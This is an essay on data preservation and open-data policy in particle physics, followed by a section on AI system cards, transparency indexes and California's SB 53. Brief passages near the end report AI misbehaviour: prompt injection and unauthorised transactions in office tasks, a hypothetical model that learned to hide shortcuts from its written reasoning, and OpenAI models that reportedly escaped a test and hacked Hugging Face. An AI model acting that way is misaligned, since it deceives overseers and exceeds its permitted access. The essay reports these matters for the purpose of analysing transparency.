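An analyst used to typing commands by hand has to learn how to write a workflow just when she is most eager to see a result. The effort may not be worth it for an analysis she will run only once or twice.

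Some evidence from CMS suggests that physicists preserve what they expect to need again. Bailey and colleagues wrote in 2022 that CMS did not systematically archive its analysis code. Despite the same shortage of time, it usually kept the numerical inputs to the final fit, because it combines the results of different analyses and has to treat their uncertainties consistently.

### Statistical models that others can run

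One practical reason collaborations didn't publish their statistical models was that few outsiders could have used them. According to Gärtner (2025), in *Accelerating Discovery*, the earliest reusable models came in a format tied to ROOT, the field's C++ software framework, which made them hard to move to other programs or to preserve. Each model was also complex and specific to its analysis.

Many LHC analyses use a type of model called HistFactory, which describes a histogram of event counts. In simplified form it is

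p(n, a | η, χ) = ∏ Pois(n_b | ν_b(η, χ)) × C(a | χ)

Here n_b is the number of events observed in bin b, and ν_b is the number expected. The Poisson term gives the probability of observing n_b events when ν_b are expected. Physicists want to measure the parameters η, such as the strength of a signal. The parameters χ stand for uncertainties, such as an imperfect energy calibration, and C describes how far other measurements, a, allow them to vary.

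With one bin, a theorist can almost do without the full model. Suppose an experiment counted 52 events where ordinary processes should give 50, with an uncertainty of 5. Her new particle would add 30, for a total of 80, which is about 2.7 standard deviations too many and counts against her theory. With dozens of bins, a single error in the energy calibration moves events from one bin to the next, so she cannot treat the bins as independent. She needs the full model to know which combinations of changes are plausible.

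The pyhf library, a Python version of HistFactory, stores the whole model in JSON, a plain text format. A theorist can easily open the file on a laptop, replace the signal with her own prediction and redo the fit.

ATLAS released the first full models in this form in 2019. Butterworth and colleagues report that all the major public tools for testing new theories soon added an interface to pyhf. By 2025 ATLAS had released models for 16 searches for supersymmetry, a popular family of theories, and these tools were using the models for 14 of those searches. Almost no other kind of shared record in particle physics is reused so consistently.

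The paper describing the pyhf software library quickly became one of the field's top-cited papers. Much of the credit therefore went to the few people who wrote the library, and the citations don't specifically reward a student who prepares the model from her own analysis for release.

Gärtner's own work shows how a contributor can benefit directly. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, had measured a rare decay of B mesons into a kaon and two neutrinos, and its result differed from the standard theory by 2.7 standard deviations. Other theories predict different energies for the particles, so changing the overall size of the signal is not enough to test them. Gärtner's method adds a table, ν₀, of how many simulated events fall into each histogram bin x for each range z of the underlying energies. The expected count for a new theory is then

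ν₁(x) = Σ_z ν₀(x, z) × w(z)

where w(z) is the ratio of the new theory's prediction to the old one. Nobody has to simulate the detector again, unless the new theory predicts many events where the old one predicts almost none.

With this method Gärtner obtained the first direct experimental limits on a broad class of alternative theories for such decays. Belle II then published the reusable model, and LHCb has adopted the method. Gärtner got a thesis and new physics results from the extra work before any outsider had used the model. That is a far better reward than a share in a few citations, although most analysts would not find a second result in their data.

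### How much physicists share

HEPData now has more than 10,000 publication records, and all four large LHC collaborations submit results to it as standard procedure. Yet Butterworth and colleagues found that only a fraction of LHC papers had reusable material there. Staff at Durham University, which runs the repository, used to prepare the data, but the collaborations now have to do it themselves. Bailey and colleagues describe results available only on a collaboration's web pages, where the linked file may be corrupt or belong to a different plot. By the time somebody notices, the people who could fix it have often left.

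A search of HEPData in March 2025 found 1,117 records with analysis code, 479 of them from the LHC. The total is at most 11% of everything on HEPData. More than 1,000 of the 1,117 have code only for Rivet, which physicists use mainly for measurements. Fewer than 120 have code for CheckMATE or MadAnalysis 5, which were built to test new theories against the results of searches for new physics.

That is the opposite of what one would expect if citations were driving people to share. Searches for new physics show the larger gain in citations, so they ought to have the most code. A likelier explanation for Rivet's success is that ATLAS and CMS made releasing Rivet code part of how they publish suitable measurements. Measurements are also easier to share. The collaboration has usually corrected them for the effects of the detector, so the code does not have to imitate it. (ATLAS has released code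 for 56 searches in a format of its own that the HEPData search cannot find, but this does not change the overall picture.)

Statistical models are even rarer. Butterworth and colleagues found 41, including 21 from studies of the top quark and 16 from the supersymmetry searches. The LHC experiments have about 2,200 records on HEPData, so there is less than one model for every 50 records. Theorists quickly took up the models that exist, so lack of demand can't explain the shortage. Preparing a model still takes work, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the collaboration. The number may rise because CMS now plans to release full models systematically.

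REANA has become more widely available. CERN's Virtual Research Environment, where physicists can find and analyse data in one place, runs its own copy of the service, according to *Data discovery, analysis and reproducibility in Virtual Research Environments* (2025). *Open LHC Monte Carlo Event Generation* (2026) lists REANA among the technologies that such shared facilities rely on. But ATLAS still described its use as limited in 2026. DPHEP's *Global Report 2026* describes work on AI tools that help physicists write the workflows REANA needs. These tools could remove much of the up-front effort, which is probably the main thing putting people off.

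There is less evidence about the use of CAP. None of the 11 physicists in the badge study had used it before, even though all worked at CERN or a partner institute and the service was about five years old. DPHEP's 2026 report has a chapter on REANA but none on CAP. Neither fact measures how many analyses CAP holds, but if most LHC analysts relied on it, there would probably be more evidence of its use. LHCb analysts rely on the central production system because they cannot easily get their data without it, but they can finish an analysis without using CAP.

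Butterworth and colleagues write that preservation still depends on the goodwill of relatively few people, and they want career paths for those who do it. Bailey and colleagues would go further and require analyses to release their data products as a condition of publication. They add that collaborations would have to provide the staff, time and recognition to make such a rule work.

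## Release rules, embargoes and the cost of keeping data

Since December 2020 the LHC collaborations have followed a common policy that sets out which data behind their papers they should release and roughly when (CERN, 2020). The policy lets physicists wait until they have little to lose by sharing, whereas badges and citations are meant to make sharing more rewarding.

The policy also builds on a duty in CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), under which the results of the laboratory's work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". This wording mentions results but not data, so a laboratory could argue that it had complied by publishing every paper while keeping every collision file to itself. Eckhard Elsen, then CERN's Director for Research and Computing, took a broader view in CERN's announcement of the policy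 (2020), saying that the Convention had already asserted a commitment to open science and that the policy set out concrete steps.

Since the collaborations are not part of CERN, their representatives helped to write the policy, and all four main collaborations endorsed it.

### Four levels of data

The policy uses four levels of data that DPHEP's founders defined in 2009:

| Level | Contents | Release by the LHC experiments |
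|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published results, with extra numbers and tables | With the paper |
| 2 | Simplified data for teaching | On a schedule each experiment chooses |
| 3 | Reconstructed collisions, simulated events and analysis software | Starting within about five years of the end of a run |
| 4 | Raw detector signals and the software to reconstruct them | Small samples only |

In the search for Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, level 1 would include the numbers behind the histogram. A level 2 file might list a few thousand photon pairs for a school class to plot. Level 3 has the energy and direction of each reconstructed photon, so a physicist could apply her own selection and look for something else. To redo the reconstruction, she would need level 4, which includes the electrical signals from the crystals.

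Level 3 matters most to outside researchers, and most of the debate about open data is about it. Level 2 data are not good enough for scientific papers, and CERN considers level 4 impractical to release in full. The raw files are enormous, and using them takes detailed knowledge of the detector. Even members of a collaboration generally have no direct access to them, because a central team does the reconstruction for everyone.

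Level 3 still limits what outsiders can study. Butterworth and colleagues point out that the released data usually lack the detail needed for complex searches for long-lived particles, which travel some distance through the detector before they decay.

The collaborations promise to release simulated events, software, documentation and worked examples along with the collision data. CERN warns that outsiders will still lack the "tacit knowledge" that physicists build up over decades of designing and running a detector. The collaborations may offer association programmes to people who want to work with them, but otherwise they promise only limited support, as their resources allow.

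### What the embargo protects

CERN says outsiders must wait because the collaboration needs time to understand and calibrate the data, and its members need time to use them. *Using CMS Open Data in research* (2021) stresses the time it takes to reprocess the data with the best available knowledge. In its own policy, CMS (2020) also says the delay lets its members "fully exploit" the data first.

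Calibration explains some of the delay, but probably not most of it. *Opportunities for theory studies with public collider data* (2022) describes embargoes in astrophysics that last six to 12 months after the data are calibrated. CERN's policy also allows an experiment to withhold data while its members are still analysing them, a reason unrelated to calibration.

Members have a reasonable claim to analyze the data first, because they spend years building and running a detector before it produces anything they can publish. If outsiders could use the data immediately, a physicist might do better to skip that work and wait for the data. An embargo of five or six years is also longer than a typical doctoral or postdoctoral project, so a student who starts on new data can finish her thesis before outsiders see it.

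Some experiments protect their members further by limiting how much they release. CMS normally releases no more than 20% of its data of a given type while it still plans to collect more. The effect is larger than it may appear. In a search with a large background, the significance of a signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. If Z is the significance in the full data, an outsider with a fraction f of the data gets

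Z(f) = Z × √f

A signal of 5 standard deviations in the full dataset, enough to claim a discovery, would shrink to about 2.2 in a fifth of the data and about 3.5 in half. Outsiders with only that portion could see a hint, but the collaboration would be far better placed to confirm it.

The embargo does not reduce the work of preparing a release and may increase it, because people forget details or leave in the meantime. *Paving the Way for Open Data* (Hogan, 2025) cites the physicists Matthew Strassler and Jesse Thaler, who argue that regular releases make a collaboration archive its data before its collective memory fades. A release deadline gives the collaboration a reason to document its data in advance.

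Delaying data release does little harm to the physics, since protons will behave the same way in ten years, whereas records about an AI model may be out of date within months. The delay matters more to outsiders who want to check a recent physics result. In 2026, the newest proton collision data they could use to test a CMS claim were from 2016.

### Late releases

The policy leaves the details to the experiments, and their schedules differ considerably. Carrera (2021), in *LHC experiments and their Open Data*, set them side by side soon after the policy came out. Together with the rules that ATLAS's *CERN Open Data Policy* page and ATLAS (2024) describe, they are:

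| Experiment | Planned release of level 3 data |
|---|---|
| CMS | Half after six years and all within ten, with the 20% limit |
| ATLAS | A quarter of each run five years after it ends and half later, up to 20% of the data available to the collaboration |
| LHCb | Half of each run five years after it ends and all after ten |
| ALICE | First releases within five years of the end of a run, with no fixed share |

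All four intend to release everything by the time the collaboration closes. For ATLAS and CMS that could be decades away.

CMS has released the most and started earliest. It adopted its first policy in 2012, eight years before CERN's, and published its first research data in November 2014. By 2023 it had released all its collisions from the LHC's first run, which ended in 2013. But since then it has fallen behind its six-year rule for proton collisions:

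| Year of the collisions | First half due | First release |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2021 | December 2021 |
| 2016 | 2022 | April 2024 |
| 2017 | 2023 | Still in preparation in July 2026 |
| 2018 | 2024 | None by July 2026 |

In 2025, Hogan expected the first data from 2017 to be released that year. In May 2026, *Open data from the CMS experiment at the LHC* (McCauley, 2026) still listed them as in preparation.

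CMS may not have broken its own rule. Its policy says it will "normally" release half the data after six years, its board can postpone a release in exceptional circumstances, and the 20% limit may sometimes apply. A shortage of staff seems a more likely cause than a wish to hold on to the data. According to McCauley, the experiment's main challenge is having the people to prepare releases and maintain the documentation. The 2016 release alone came with more than 20,000 sets of simulated events. File size is becoming less of a problem, since files in the newest CMS format are about 95% smaller than those in the previous one.

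The other experiments have also been slow. ATLAS published its first research data in July 2024, about half a year later than its five-year rule implied. The data cover two years of collisions, according to CERN's *ATLAS releases 65 TB of open data for research* (2024). These collisions took place in 2015 and 2016, so some were almost nine years old. ATLAS counts the five years from the end of a run, which in this case lasted until 2018, so data from an individual collision can be much more than five years old when released.

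In 2021, ALICE expected to start filling the portal with data in a new format the following year. In October 2025, it uploaded its first complete dataset from the second run, about 5% of that run's data. The new format had shrunk this dataset from 1.2 petabytes to about 52 terabytes. ALICE now plans to have about half of the run's data on the portal by 2029, more than ten years after the run ended.

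In December 2023, LHCb released all the data from its first run, about 800 terabytes. It decided that the data from the second run was too large to release in the same way, so it opened a service that makes files on request (LHCb, 2026). A user chooses a dataset, the particles to study and the quantities she needs. After the LHCb team reviews the request, the collaboration's central production system makes the files for her to download. She doesn't have to learn LHCb's own software, which the earlier release required.

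This service gives people access to data from the second run about two years after half of that data was due for release. According to DPHEP's 2026 report, it received about 20 requests in its first few months, from theorists, people testing software and physicists working with school students. However, users depend on LHCb to approve their requests and keep the service running. LHCb also doesn't promise to store the files permanently, although it is working on a way to do so for some of them.

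Neither CERN's policy nor CMS's sets a penalty for a late release. Even so, the CERN Open Data Portal held more than five petabytes by April 2026, and the collaborations were still releasing data. A published schedule without penalties seems to be enough to get data released eventually, but not on time.

### What outsiders did with the data

The first new physics result from CMS open data appeared in 2017, when Larkoski, Thaler and colleagues used collisions from 2010 to study how quarks and gluons split into sprays of particles. Carrera counted about 30 articles using CMS open data by June 2021, roughly half of them in indexed journals. By September 2025 more than 80 papers, most of them from small groups, had cited the data. Hogan describes the growth as steady and nearly linear. Between the two counts, an average of about 12 new papers appeared each year.

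These counts are only a rough guide, because Carrera's was approximate and a paper that cites a dataset may use it for a new measurement or just to test software. Still, some of the work would have been hard without real collisions. In 2025 Gambhir, Thaler and colleagues trained a neural network to look for unusual events among pairs of muons that physicists normally reject as background. They recovered a clear signal of a known particle, the upsilon, which showed that the method could find something in the rejected data.

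Older experiments give some evidence that easier access leads more outsiders to use the data. CERN's previous large collider, LEP, collided electrons and positrons from 1989 to 2000 and had four experiments. Most of the recent papers by outsiders on LEP data use data from one experiment, ALEPH. DPHEP's 2026 report suggests that ALEPH's fairly open access policy may be the reason. DELPHI, another of the four, later changed its policy, and the first outside paper on its data followed in 2025, which is consistent with that explanation but is only one paper.

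Before these releases, many physicists worried that outsiders would misread the data, as the 2009 survey showed. A capable theorist who did not know the detector might mistake a fault for a new particle, and the collaboration would then have to spend time explaining the mistake to journalists and colleagues. But the 2022 paper on public collider data reports that its authors knew of no claim of new physics by outsiders using open data from CMS or any other collider experiment.

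This record is reassuring, but it partly reflects how hard the data are to use and how few people use them. Anyone able to get through the software and documentation is probably fairly careful. The collaboration has also usually searched the same collisions already, so an outsider who found a large signal would have good reason to doubt it. The record might be worse if the experiments released new data immediately.

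Collaborations also try to avoid blame for outsiders' mistakes. CERN's policy makes outsiders responsible for the claims in their papers and asks them to make those papers clearly distinguishable from the collaboration's own. MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, does not ask to review papers based on its open data. It released the data in 2025, while its members were still preparing 15 papers, including work by 12 students and postdocs. Because the experiment had ended long before, releasing everything at once seemed more efficient than doing it in stages. Its members evidently did not think outsiders would ruin their remaining papers.

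A more lasting objection is that preparing data for outsiders takes time that physicists could spend on their own research. This objection applies even if outsiders make no mistakes with the data.

### A few thousandths of the cost

Keeping the data usable is also work, but DPHEP thinks it is a bargain. DPHEP's 2023 review estimates that a dedicated preservation project takes roughly 10 person-years. An experiment of the kind it considered takes a few thousand person-years, plus construction costs of several hundred million. If we take 3,000 person-years and ignore construction, preservation adds

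10 / 3,000 ≈ 0.3%

to the cost. In return, DPHEP estimates that about 10% of publications came from dedicated preservation projects.

The main evidence comes from two programmes. BABAR studied collisions of electrons and positrons at SLAC in California until 2008. H1 and ZEUS were experiments at HERA, a collider at the German laboratory DESY that stopped in 2007. DPHEP counted their papers before and after 2012, roughly when their preservation systems took over:

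| Programme | Papers before 2012 | Papers after 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABAR | 471 | 154 | 33% |
| H1 and ZEUS | 436 | 62 | 14% |

Arbey and colleagues (2025) put the gain at HERA at 17%, which would be about 74 papers instead of 62. The extra 12 may have been published since the count of 62. Arbey and colleagues also write that BABAR produced "more than a third" of its publications this way, which doesn't match the table. The 154 later papers equal a third of the number published before 2012, but only a quarter of the total.

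The estimate of 10 person-years does not include the time of volunteers, who make up most of the people looking after old data. According to DPHEP's review, the usual discussions with funding agencies do not cover this work. The estimate also leaves out the time physicists need to write the extra papers.

Some of the papers would also have appeared anyway. DPHEP finds that physicists routinely publish for at least five years after an experiment stops, and the count for BABAR starts only four years after it stopped. Many of the 154 papers counted must have been well under way in 2012. The LEP experiments also kept publishing for years, although they had no clear plan for organising the work after their funding ended. There is no comparison group of similar experiments that preserved nothing.

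A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose an experiment uses 3,000 person-years to produce 500 papers, or six person-years per paper. Preservation then brings 50 more papers. If each of these takes two person-years to write, and volunteers spend another 30 person-years looking after the data, the cost of each paper that would not otherwise have existed is

(10 + 30) / n + 2

where n is the number of such papers. If all 50 are truly extra, each costs 2.8 person-years. If only half are, each costs 3.6. The cost reaches the experiment's average of six only when n falls to 10, meaning that 40 of the 50 papers would have appeared anyway.

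So preservation may cost several times what DPHEP estimates and still be good value, at least for large experiments with unusual data. Counting papers treats them all as equally important, and the most important results often come early. One exception is the new measurement of the W boson's mass from CDF, a Fermilab experiment, which was published about a decade after CDF stopped taking data in 2011. DPHEP's count also leaves out papers that outsiders write with the preserved data, and the use of old data to train physicists for new experiments. Groups preparing for a future electron-ion collider in the United States have joined H1 and ZEUS partly for this reason.

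Storage accounts for little of the cost of keeping data. All the data from one LEP experiment now fit on a single tape cartridge. Butterworth and colleagues describe the cost of preserving even the LHC's petabytes of open data as minimal compared with the cost of running the collider.

Keeping the software working is the expensive part of preserving data. One approach is to freeze it in a virtual machine, which imitates an old computer. This takes little effort at first, but the software can fail when the systems it connects to change. Some analyses of CMS open data stopped working when the data servers began to require newer encryption than the frozen system could handle. The alternative is to keep moving the software to current systems and checking that it still gives the right answers. H1 has done this several times since 2012 and can still simulate new events.

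### Why so few experiments do it

Arbey and colleagues estimate that only "a few percent" of particle physics experiments take an active part in data preservation. They reached this estimate by comparing CERN's register of experiments with the list of those involved in DPHEP.

The figure may overstate the losses. Some experiments probably preserve data without joining DPHEP, and many old datasets are no longer very useful because later experiments have measured the same things better. The Japanese experiment Belle planned to maintain its first dataset only through 2023, by which time it expected its successor to be more precise. The experiments in DPHEP's table may also have had more to gain than most, so not every small experiment could necessarily get 10% more papers.

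But the main obstacle is probably that the people who benefit from preserved data are not the ones who fund or do the work of preserving it. The same problem discourages physicists from documenting their analyses. When an experiment stops, its funding falls, its technical staff move to other projects, and laboratories and agencies press the rest to move on too. According to DPHEP's review, some prominent scientists advised colleagues to "publish your last paper and leave". The review leaves open whether funders see research on preserved data as "subversive, tolerated or highly valued".

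Data can also become unusable while an experiment is still running, as happened with the ATLAS and CMS searches that nobody can now reproduce. ATLAS has decided to keep all its raw data, but it no longer actively supports processing collisions from the LHC's first run. It will also stop supporting those from the second and third runs once the upgraded collider is operating, because recalibrating them takes immense effort. For analyses, it will keep only the compact format that it also releases as open data. Physicists inside ATLAS will then depend on much the same files as outsiders, which gives them a good reason to make the public version complete.

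### Lost and rescued data

Files that are preserved but not used can become corrupt without anyone noticing. DELPHI recently checked its old files and found that some were corrupt, including one that had held the raw data of the first pair of W bosons ever recorded at an electron-positron collider. Another file contained a copy, so the team could reconstruct the event again. CERN holds several copies of the LEP data, all in the same building. A Czech group has downloaded DELPHI's open data, 32 terabytes in about 450,000 files, to its own servers to keep a copy somewhere else. The group needed no special arrangement because the data were already public.

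JADE, an experiment that ran at DESY from 1979 to 1986, shows that a few determined people can save an experiment's data and software. Its physicists helped to discover the gluon and published their last regular results in 1991. In the 2000s, a small group revived the software, about 50,000 lines of Fortran that had run on IBM computers. The group later moved the programs to ordinary Linux machines and made new simulations possible. The data take up less than a terabyte and are now kept at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich.

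No later experiment has covered JADE's range of energies, so its data were still worth analysing. The group used them to measure the strength of the strong force, with methods and theoretical calculations that did not exist when JADE was running. The collaboration agreed in 2022 to make the data public, and the data were added to CERN's portal in 2026, 40 years after the last collision.

Other data have also become more useful with age. A group working with ALEPH data from 1994 trained a modern neural network to recognise the sprays of particles that bottom quarks produce. The network rejected up to ten times as much background as the experiment's own methods. Graham Wilson of the University of Kansas quickly reproduced an OPAL result from 2000 and can now run all of the experiment's software on a laptop. He had wanted to use the data earlier, but technical problems that others have since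 solved put him off.

Rescues like these depend on somebody having enough knowledge and free time, and DPHEP warns experiments not to count on them. Once the host laboratory withdraws, if there is no other plan, the data will usually be deleted unless someone acts.

BABAR came close to this. SLAC ended its support for the experiment in February 2021, more than 12 years after the last collisions. The collaboration moved its data to a computing centre in Germany, with further copies in France and at CERN, and set up a new analysis system at the University of Victoria in Canada. Physicists have published 12 analyses since that system started in 2022, and several more are under way. BABAR also has the largest sample of one type of upsilon particle, and the collaboration knows of no plan by the experiment's Japanese successor to collect more.

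The system now needs money that the collaboration does not have. Almost all of its hardware is 10 to 20 years old, and several machines have already failed. Older members are retiring, and younger ones have moved to other experiments. In DPHEP's 2026 report, Marcus Ebert of BABAR says that without funding, the system will eventually fail completely.

In May 2026 BABAR's council voted unanimously to look for a way to preserve everything and make it public. By then its members had little to lose from competition, and opening the data had become the best chance of preserving the data. The data are already at CERN, so putting them on the portal may be fairly simple. Analysing all of them is harder because it takes many computers running BABAR's old software, and the collaboration knows of no open system that offers this to the public.

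## Why AI developers publish model and system cards

Many AI developers published system cards before any law required it. They publish them when they release a model, which is when competition matters most. BABAR's members, by contrast, agreed to open their data once they had little left to lose from competition.

The idea goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019), which proposed that every trained model should come with a short document explaining what the model was for, how its developers had tested it and whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. One of the paper's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, which a short document can cover because the program does only one thing.

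A model that writes code, browses the web and answers medical questions needs far more testing than a model that does one task. Developers also began to describe the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, as well as the model itself. OpenAI called the document it released with GPT-4 in 2023 a system card. Some cards from 2026 are hundreds of pages long.

### What outsiders can check

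A typical card now reports how capable the model is, how easily people can misuse it and how it behaves when it works alone. It also gives the developer's view on whether the model crosses any of the company's risk thresholds.

Many of the results compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. It is also less likely to do damage in realistic office tasks, for instance by making unauthorised transactions or losing data. Some findings are less favourable, and OpenAI concludes from its results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

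An outsider who wanted to check such results would need the test material, and companies rarely publish it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models:

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
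| Overlap between the tests and the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 1 |
| Measured effect of safeguards built into the model | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those measurements | 0 |

Without a figure for the overlap between test and training data, even the capability scores are hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and 100 of them were in the training data with their answers. If the model gets all 100 right and 60% of the other 400, it scores 68%, and a reader of the card would overestimate its accuracy on new questions.

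Anyone can pay to use a released model and run public tests on it, but they usually can't test it without its safeguards and may not even know which model they are using. In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked for the risk evaluations, Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which suggests that Deep Think users had already been using a new model. Google also said that it had done additional safety evaluations before the launch.

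Cards are also difficult to compare because each company chooses its own tests and headings. In 2026, Partnership on AI published draft disclosure recommendations that address a similar problem in companies' financial, sustainability and other public reports. The recommendations are meant to help companies identify material information about AI, which is information whose omission could reasonably affect a reader's decisions. Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to adopt other practices from formal reporting, such as covering standard topics, using the same methods from year to year and publishing on a predictable schedule. Cards are hard to fit to such a schedule because companies publish them whenever they release a model. Partnership on AI's recommendations are voluntary and still a draft, so they have probably had little effect on cards so far.

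### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses. Two team members score every item separately and then settle their disagreements, which affected about one score in ten in 2025. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

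Part of the fall reflects changes in the scoring rather than in what companies do. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often to make them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for almost any clear description of several capabilities, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically targeted in the later stages of training.

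The mix of companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives scores for the four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be

(13 × 40.69 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49

So about half of the 17-point fall disappears when we leave out companies scored for the first time. Even this comparison is imperfect, because five of the companies in the 2024 average were no longer included in 2025.

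Some companies also stopped cooperating. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report on themselves, but in 2025 only 30% did. Mistral did not, so the team compiled Mistral's report from public sources. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher, which may explain part of the drop in Mistral's score.

But some of the decline is real. Meta did submit a report in 2025 and still lost 29 points. It had released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but not in 2025.

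The total score is also a poor guide to safety records, since about a third of the indicators concern matters such as training data, computing power and water use. OpenAI earned at most three of the 34 points available for these. It earned 60% of the points for risks, compared with an average of 32% across all companies, and 80% of the points for safeguards in the model, compared with an average of 37%. An outsider who cares about dangerous behaviour would learn more from OpenAI's documents than its place in the ranking suggests.

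The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It covers models that were current in May 2025, before California's transparency law took effect, so we can't use it to judge whether the law has changed anything.

### Customers, reputation and staff

Commercial incentives could explain why 12 companies published capability results but only four published risk results. Good capability scores help sell a model. Wan and colleagues point out that risk results could increase a company's liability and the chance that customers sue.

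Business customers may still want documentation of training data and computing power, because they are responsible for what the model does in their own products. The three highest scorers in the Index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points in these two areas as the others did.

Several things weaken this evidence. Amazon, the fourth company, scored only 39. One company that declined to take part told the team that such transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. If firms like that one stay out of the Index, companies that sell to businesses will look more open as a group than they are. A large customer can also ask for documents privately, under a confidentiality agreement, without the public ever seeing them.

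Reputation seems to matter to some extent. When the Index team sent companies their draft scores in 2025, the companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing on how they prevent theft of their models. In the 2025 Index, eight of 13 disclosed enough about this to earn the point. The Index scores companies, which are teams, and the physicists who tried CAP's leaderboards were more comfortable with credit for teams than for individuals.

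Companies may care more about avoiding a bad score than about earning a good one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, came in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies don't want to look secretive but have little to gain from standing out as open.

It is less clear whether concern for reputation would lead a company to publish a mistake that nobody outside could have found. Suppose a developer discovers that it accidentally penalised a model during training for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model may have learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them. If so, anyone who relied on the written reasoning would overestimate how much the model's behaviour had improved.

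An account of this error would help other developers avoid it and might earn the company some trust. It would also be fairly safe to publish, since an error that harmed nobody gives outsiders little reason to sue. A mistake that had injured a customer would test the company's openness much more. Readers of a card can't tell how many mistakes it leaves out.

Staff may also push for publication. Many AI researchers come from universities, where publishing is normal, and a company that hides its results may find it harder to hire them. There is little direct evidence that such pressure affects cards. But the Index shows that companies in the same market behave very differently, and Wan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. Its staff's views could well influence that choice.

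In California, employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents can now report a breach of the state's transparency law to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for it. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain colleagues, but not publication.

### Influence on the rules

A company that already publishes cards has a reason to support a law requiring them, because the law would add little to its work and would bind its competitors too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI opposed it, but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's own models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

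OpenAI has since gone further and now calls for mandatory national rules, with common tests and independent assessment. Common tests would make cards much easier to compare. They would also apply to every American competitor, so the proposal is consistent with both a real worry about safety and an interest in shaping the rules.

Voluntary publication has already influenced the form of the law. The California legislature built SB 53 around safety frameworks, which are companies' written plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It noted that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry practice. Companies that published frameworks early have an advantage because they can largely comply by continuing to write them.

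### Duties in California and the European Union

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The basic report has to give only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

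Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and follow it. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under the framework. Publishing this information in a system card counts as compliance. The law encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports.

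A company may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety. It then has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is a small preservation duty of the sort that physicists lack. It covers only the text of the documents, however, and the law doesn't tell companies to keep the test transcripts behind them. (SB 53 also requires reports of serious incidents, which go to a state office.)

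The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to preserve a model's technical documentation, but only recommends making it public. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep the documentation up to date and preserve it for at least 10 years after the model's release. They provide it to the EU's AI Office on request and, within 14 days, to businesses that build on the model. Signing is optional, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

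The two sets of rules differ much as CERN's open portal and CAP do. A researcher in California can read a short public summary, while a European official can ask for a fuller document that the researcher may never see. New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the allegation concerns the framework OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. The framework set out four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model), each with up to three tiers of severity. But OpenAI's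 cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself and for GPT-6 Astra did not assign a tier in any category.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed these models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. Under that framework, it rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project objects that the framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently been warning about.

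OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. A missing tier label may therefore not be a breach.

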